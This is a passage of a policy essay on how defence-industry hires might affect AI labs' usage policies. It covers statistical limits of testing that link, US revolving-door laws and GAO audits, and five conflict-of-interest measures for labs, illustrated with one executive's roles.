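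There are ten ways to choose two labs out of five, so even if OpenAI and Meta loosened their policies the most, the p-value would be 0.1. Measuring the policies more precisely can't lower it. Seven labs, two of them with defence hires, would allow 21 pairs and a lowest p-value of just under 0.05. But the extra labs would probably be smaller or foreign, and so under different pressures from the first five.

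The test also assumes that any two labs were equally likely to be the ones that hired from defence firms, but labs that want military customers have more reason to hire from them. It further assumes that one lab's policy doesn't affect another's, which is wrong if labs imitate each other. The result also depends on which labs are put in the hiring group. Meta belongs there only if Scale AI counts as a defence-AI firm, and Anthropic does if a partnership with Palantir counts as well as hiring.

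### What inside evidence could add

A lab's internal records could show the order of events better than anything public. The most useful would be the approval for the vacancy, the edit history of the policy and the minutes of the meeting where managers adopted it. Together they could show when managers chose a direction, who proposed the wording and whether the safety team objected.

But people sometimes write records to justify what they have already done. Michael's four-page memo on the risk from Anthropic is dated 2 March, three days after Trump and Hegseth announced the ban. On its own, the memo could suggest that officials had studied the danger before acting, but his friendly email two days later gives a different impression. An assessor should therefore compare formal documents with ordinary messages from the same weeks, and remember that the most sensitive conversations may have left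 no record.

Interviewers can ask about those conversations, including what the lab would have done if the newcomer had turned the job down, or who changed their mind and when. The answers depend on memory and self-interest, though. Managers may claim they had always planned the change, while a newcomer may exaggerate their influence. People who resigned are easier to reach than those who stayed, but they are likely to be more critical. Caitlin Kalinowski wrote that her resignation from OpenAI was "about principle, not people". That could mean that no colleague was to blame, or that she was too polite to name one. Staff with clearances may be unable to discuss the most relevant work.

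Staff surveys can reach people who would never resign or talk to a reporter. The best survey would ask the same employees the same questions before and after the hires, such as whether they would delay a release over a safety concern and what they think would happen to them if they did. If answers changed mainly in the teams the newcomers joined, hiring would be a more plausible cause than a new Pentagon policy that affected everyone.

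Surveys can mislead when the people with the most to say don't answer. Suppose 400 of a lab's 1,000 staff are afraid to raise concerns, and 30% of them respond, compared with 60% of the others. With 120 answers from frightened staff and 360 from the rest, the survey would put the share who are afraid at 25%, when the true figure is 40%. If fear spread after the defence hires and made more people stay silent, the reported share could even fall. Having an outside organisation collect the answers and withhold results for very small teams would reduce this problem, but small teams may be where the newcomers have had the most influence.

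## Rules for people who move between the two sides

A lab can set rules for people who come from defence-AI firms without first showing that those hires have changed anything at the lab. Similarly, a judge who owns shares in one of the parties has to leave the case, whether or not the shares would have affected the verdict. The US government has long had similar rules for its former officials. Those rules hardly affect an engineer who goes from Palantir to OpenAI, but their record shows how people get round them.

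### What the law already covers

The main federal rules apply to people who leave the government:

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it forbids | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. 207 | All former executive-branch staff | Representing anyone to the government on a specific matter, such as a contract, in which they were substantially involved | Life |
| 18 U.S.C. 207 | The same people | The same, for matters they were only responsible for in their last year | Two years |
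| 18 U.S.C. 207 | Senior officials | Trying to influence their old agency on an employer's behalf | One year |
| Procurement Integrity Act | Officials with certain roles in contracts over $10 million | Taking pay from that contractor | One year |
| Section 1045 of the 2018 defence authorisation act | Generals, admirals and equivalent civilians | Lobbying on Pentagon business | One or two years, by rank |

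According to *18 U.S.C. § 207*, a guide to the statute, none of the law's restrictions stops anyone from taking a job. A former official may help a contractor prepare its case to their old agency if they stay out of the meeting and share no inside information. The Procurement Integrity Act comes closer to an employment ban, but it lets them work for a division of the same contractor if that division makes a different product.

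Section 1045 is stricter but harder to follow. A former official has to understand four categories of forbidden communication and 19 exceptions, according to *Effects of Certain Ethics Requirements on DOD Hiring, Retention, and Operations*, a study for the Pentagon's ethics office (Levine, Barna and colleagues, 2024). *Strict New DOD Revolving Door Prohibitions Effective Now*, a law firm's note, points out that the section also has no penalties of its own.

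Dan Driscoll's move from Army secretary to OpenAI shows how much the rules allow. His job includes working with government officials, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI taps former US army secretary Dan Driscoll for national security role* (2026). Section 1045 probably bars him from lobbying the Pentagon until about September 2028. It also restricts behind-the-scenes help with lobbying, but the Pentagon applies that restriction only to lobbying of other agencies, so Driscoll could probably help his colleagues prepare a pitch to the Army straight away.

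The Pentagon wants Congress to loosen section 1045 in the defence authorisation bill for 2027. The proposal would end the one-year limits and the restriction on behind-the-scenes work, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *Pentagon Wants To Make Military-Industrial Complex's Revolving Door Spin Even Faster*. The most senior people would still face a two-year limit, but only on lobbying the part of the department where they used to work, so Driscoll might be free to lobby the Navy. In arguing for the change, the Pentagon repeats phrases from Levine and colleagues, who concluded that the behind-the-scenes restriction has little benefit. The Pentagon also warns of an "adverse effect" on retention, but Levine and colleagues found no measurable effect on it.

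A similar attempt failed in 2020. A spokeswoman told Roll Call that its aim was to make the rules consistent with criminal law (*Pentagon looks to undo parts of revolving door law*, 2020). Another bill, *HR 8544* (2026), would instead tighten the rules by banning former senior officials from lobbying for five years. Congress was still negotiating the defence bill in mid-November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

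### Moves from one company to another

None of these laws applies to a move between two private companies, unless the person is a former official who still has duties from that time. The companies could try to slow such moves with non-compete agreements, in which employees promise not to work for a competitor for a while after leaving. But California, where most of the frontier labs have their headquarters, voids these agreements "no matter how narrowly tailored" (California Code's *Business and Professions Code § 16600* (2026)).

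Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 16600.5*, the state has also refused since 2024 to recognise non-competes signed elsewhere, and employees can sue an employer that tries to enforce one. An engineer who signed one in Texas and then took a job in San Francisco could rely on this law. However, no California appeals court had ruled on its reach when Fisher Phillips's *One Year of California's New Non-Compete Law* reviewed the early cases. An exception lets employees whose own lawyer helped negotiate the contract agree to another state's law or courts (Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024)). Senior executives are the most likely to have a lawyer, and they also have the most influence over safety.

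A Californian lab generally can't make departing staff wait a year before joining Anduril. It has much more freedom to restrict people it still employs because, according to SHRM, an association of personnel managers, the state's ban on non-competes doesn't cancel the duties that staff owe an employer while they work there. The lab could therefore hire an engineer from Anduril immediately but impose a cooling-off period by keeping them off Anduril business for the first year or two.

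### How well cooling-off rules have worked

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has studied the Pentagon's rules since the 1980s. The law then required many former officials to report jobs with defence contractors. GAO's *DOD Revolving Door* (1989) found that the law exempted about 20% of the middle-ranking and senior people it might have covered, because they didn't work for major contractors. Congress also banned some procurement officials from taking pay from major contractors for two years. GAO's *Post-DOD Employment* (1987) found that the Pentagon's draft regulation excused anyone who worked less than 32 hours a week, an exception Congress had not made. GAO later found that the ban kept few people out of contractor jobs.

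Congress repealed the reporting rules in 1996, and contractors have since struggled to identify the former officials they employ. *Revolving Door Needs Repair*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, reports that in 2008 contractors could identify only 1,263 of the 2,435 people GAO was studying. For GAO's *Post-Government Employment Restrictions* (2021), ten contractors named 816 people, while military and tax records indicated 1,149. The share identified rose from 52% to 71%, though the two audits covered different companies. The contractors may not have been hiding anyone, since no law required them to keep such lists. One company's personnel system recorded whether someone had worked for the government, but not which agency.

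Pentagon ethics officials knew of only a handful of violations by former staff in the decade before the 2021 audit. The department's inspector general doesn't count violations or investigate every allegation, so the low number doesn't necessarily mean that people mostly obey the rules. In one case from 2017, an official working on a huge cloud-computing contract was also seeking a job with Amazon, which wanted the contract. The inspector general found that he had hidden the job talks and made false statements about them. The Justice Department declined to prosecute.

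GAO's audits suggest that a rule is weak if it depends on people reporting themselves and nobody checks. This matters for the labs because GAO also found that companies selling mainly commercial products had fewer safeguards than weapons makers, and most labs are closer to the commercial companies. The audits measure compliance, so they can't show whether cooling-off rules make decisions fairer.

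### Five measures, in the order a lab would apply them

A lab could adopt most of these measures as ordinary staff policy. Its board should apply them to executives and directors, since a middle manager can't realistically exclude the chief executive from a decision.

The lab would begin by asking everyone to declare their past employers, shares, outside posts, reserve service and current job talks. Shares need particular attention because a Palantir veteran whose old stock is worth more than their new salary stands to gain from the lab's deals with Palantir, whatever they think of the company. Declarations take little time but require staff to give up some privacy, and people with clearances may be unable to name every former customer. The easiest way to evade the rule is to say nothing, as the official who wanted to join Amazon did. The lab can check for omissions by comparing the declarations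 with public profiles, much as GAO compared contractors' lists with tax records.

Once the lab knows what interests people have, it can ask them to recuse themselves from decisions about a former employer, including those on partnerships, exceptions to the usage policy, tests of a joint product and inquiries into how the company used a model. Two years would be reasonable, or longer if the person keeps shares in the company. Recusal would prevent the lab from fully using the employee who knows the company best, a problem that Levine and colleagues also found at the Pentagon.

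People can evade recusal by advising whoever decides in their place. A partial remedy is to limit them to answering factual questions in writing and to keep the answers with the record of the decision. If a lab has a Palantir partnership and dozens of former Palantir employees but records no recusals in a year, the rule probably isn't working.

The lab should bar the few people who can approve or stop a release from holding outside posts at defence companies. Recusal is not enough for them, because one decision about a model can affect every military customer at once, so they would have to stand aside from much of their job. The ban should cover any post with pay, shares or duties, however few the hours, because some people would try to keep an informal or part-time role. Frequent waivers would be a sign that the ban was failing. The lab would lose some good candidates, particularly for its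 board, since experienced defence experts often have several such posts.

Reserve service needs different treatment because a federal law, the Uniformed Services Employment and Reemployment Rights Act, forbids employers to deny people jobs or promotions because they serve in the reserves. A lab should therefore handle reserve service by recusing reservists from particular decisions, and take legal advice even on that.

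The fourth measure would bar anyone who approves a model for military use from reporting to the head of government business or earning a bonus from military contracts. Some deals will take longer, and the lab may lose a few. A lab can get around the rule by signing a contract before it has settled the safeguards, as OpenAI did with the Pentagon. Comparing the date of each safety approval with the date of the contract would reveal this.

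Finally, the lab would publish yearly counts of moves to and from defence-AI firms, sorted by type of job and including outside posts. Counting them takes little work if the lab keeps a searchable record of new hires' past employers. Small counts could identify individuals, but the lab could report them as "10 or fewer", as GAO did. A lab could make the total look smaller by defining defence firms narrowly or leaving out people who joined when it bought their company.

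Outside counts help expose such gaps. The Revolving Door Project has identified more than 100 former senior Biden officials in the AI industry, and links only three to Palantir, far fewer than to OpenAI. But trackers like this depend mostly on public information, so they miss people too. A regulator could require companies to report these counts and check them against payroll records, which outside groups can't see.

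### One executive with three posts

Joseph Larson runs OpenAI's government business, sits on the board of Arkenstone Defense and is a colonel in the Marine Corps Reserve. Nothing public suggests he has misused any of these posts, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the rules it applies to him.

Federal law now restricts him less than his career might suggest. He left his Pentagon job in 2024, so any one-year or two-year limits from it will have expired by the end of 2026. He still can't represent OpenAI on a specific contract that he worked on substantially as an official, but this ban normally doesn't cover new contracts. His move from Anduril to OpenAI triggered no federal restriction. When he is on duty as a reserve officer, he must generally stay out of matters that affect the finances of OpenAI or Arkenstone.

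To see what the five measures would add, suppose a start-up wants to sell the Marine Corps a planning tool that runs on an OpenAI model. The start-up pays Arkenstone to handle its accreditation, and the Marines want the model to refuse fewer requests.

- **Declaration.** Larson would tell OpenAI about the Arkenstone seat, any pay or shares that come with it, his reserve duties and any Anduril stock he still owns. OpenAI would also need to know that the start-up is an Arkenstone client, which Arkenstone may have promised to keep confidential. In that case he would have to stand aside without giving the reason.
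- **Recusal.** He would take no part in the deal at OpenAI or at Arkenstone. His deputy could negotiate for OpenAI but should report to someone else while doing so, such as the general counsel, because a deputy who still answers to Larson isn't independent of him. If Anduril were a rival bidder, his old job there would be another reason to stand aside.
- **Outside posts.** He doesn't seem to approve releases, so he could keep the Arkenstone seat. If OpenAI gave him a vote on exceptions to its usage policy, he would have to give up either the vote or the seat.
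- **Release authority.** He or his deputy could explain why the Marines find refusals annoying. The safety team would decide whether to change the model, before anyone signed the contract.
- **Yearly count.** OpenAI would have counted him in 2025 as a direct move from Anduril. The Arkenstone seat would appear in the 2026 figures only if OpenAI counted outside posts as well as moves.

These rules would work if such deals came up a few times a year. But if half of OpenAI's government customers used Arkenstone, Larson would have to stand aside so often that he couldn't do his job, and giving up the seat would be simpler.

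Arkenstone seems to value the combination. Its chief executive, Peter Dixon, praised Larson's experience of Pentagon policy, a fast-growing defence company and a frontier lab, according to ExecutiveBiz. A week earlier, Arkenstone had named Jason Rathje, founding director of the Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital, as executive chairman. The office connects military technology companies with investors. It once hired a consultant part-time while she kept her job at a private advisory firm doing similar work (Vox's *This job shows the tricky relationship*). This was legal, but ethics experts told Vox that outsiders would struggle to verify that no conflicts arose, because part-time government employees disclose less to the public.

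### Objections to the rules

Strict rules might put off the people labs need to protect models from foreign spies. Levine and colleagues found fairly strong anecdotal evidence that post-employment rules had made it harder for the Pentagon to recruit civilian specialists. They had no data that could test this, and many of the people they interviewed were former officials with an interest in looser rules. The objection is still plausible, but it applies less to these five measures than to a hiring ban, because a security chief from Palantir could take the job and would only have to stay out of decisions about Palantir. Having to sell shares could deter people more, so a lab might let them choose between selling and a longer recusal.

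The rules could also end up punishing veterans. A former army medic who trains models at a lab has no more of a conflict of interest than any other colleague. A lab that treated everyone with military experience as suspect would be much stricter than the government, whose tighter limits mainly apply to senior and procurement staff. GAO put only 7% of the about 1.5 million people who left the Pentagon's service between 2014 and 2019 in those groups.

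Some proposed laws are drafted less carefully. POGO supports a bill that would stop certain part-time government employees who also work for large contractors from communicating with agencies that have contracts with those contractors. If the bill covered reserve officers, many reservists might have to choose between their commission and a job in government sales. That may be reasonable for Larson, who sells to the armed forces he serves in, but it would be excessive for a reservist who tests models and occasionally briefs the customer.

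The hardest objection to answer is that rules push influence into private conversations. Ben Freeman of the Quincy Institute, a think tank, told Responsible Statecraft in *DoD wants to water down curbs to let ex-officials lobby more* that former officials can dodge cooling-off periods by "consulting" behind the scenes. Critics of the Pentagon's proposal therefore want to keep the restriction on behind-the-scenes work. Levine and colleagues think the restriction is too broad, because they mainly worry about former officials using personal connections to sway their old colleagues, which they can't easily do without contacting them.

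Copying the federal limits on contact would achieve little inside a lab, where the person with the conflict may sit next to the person making the decision and the lab can't monitor every conversation. But a lab can make sure that whoever makes the decision has no conflict of interest and has to give written reasons. If a former Anduril engineer privately persuaded the decision-maker, the engineer's argument would then have to appear in those reasons, where the safety team could read and dispute it.
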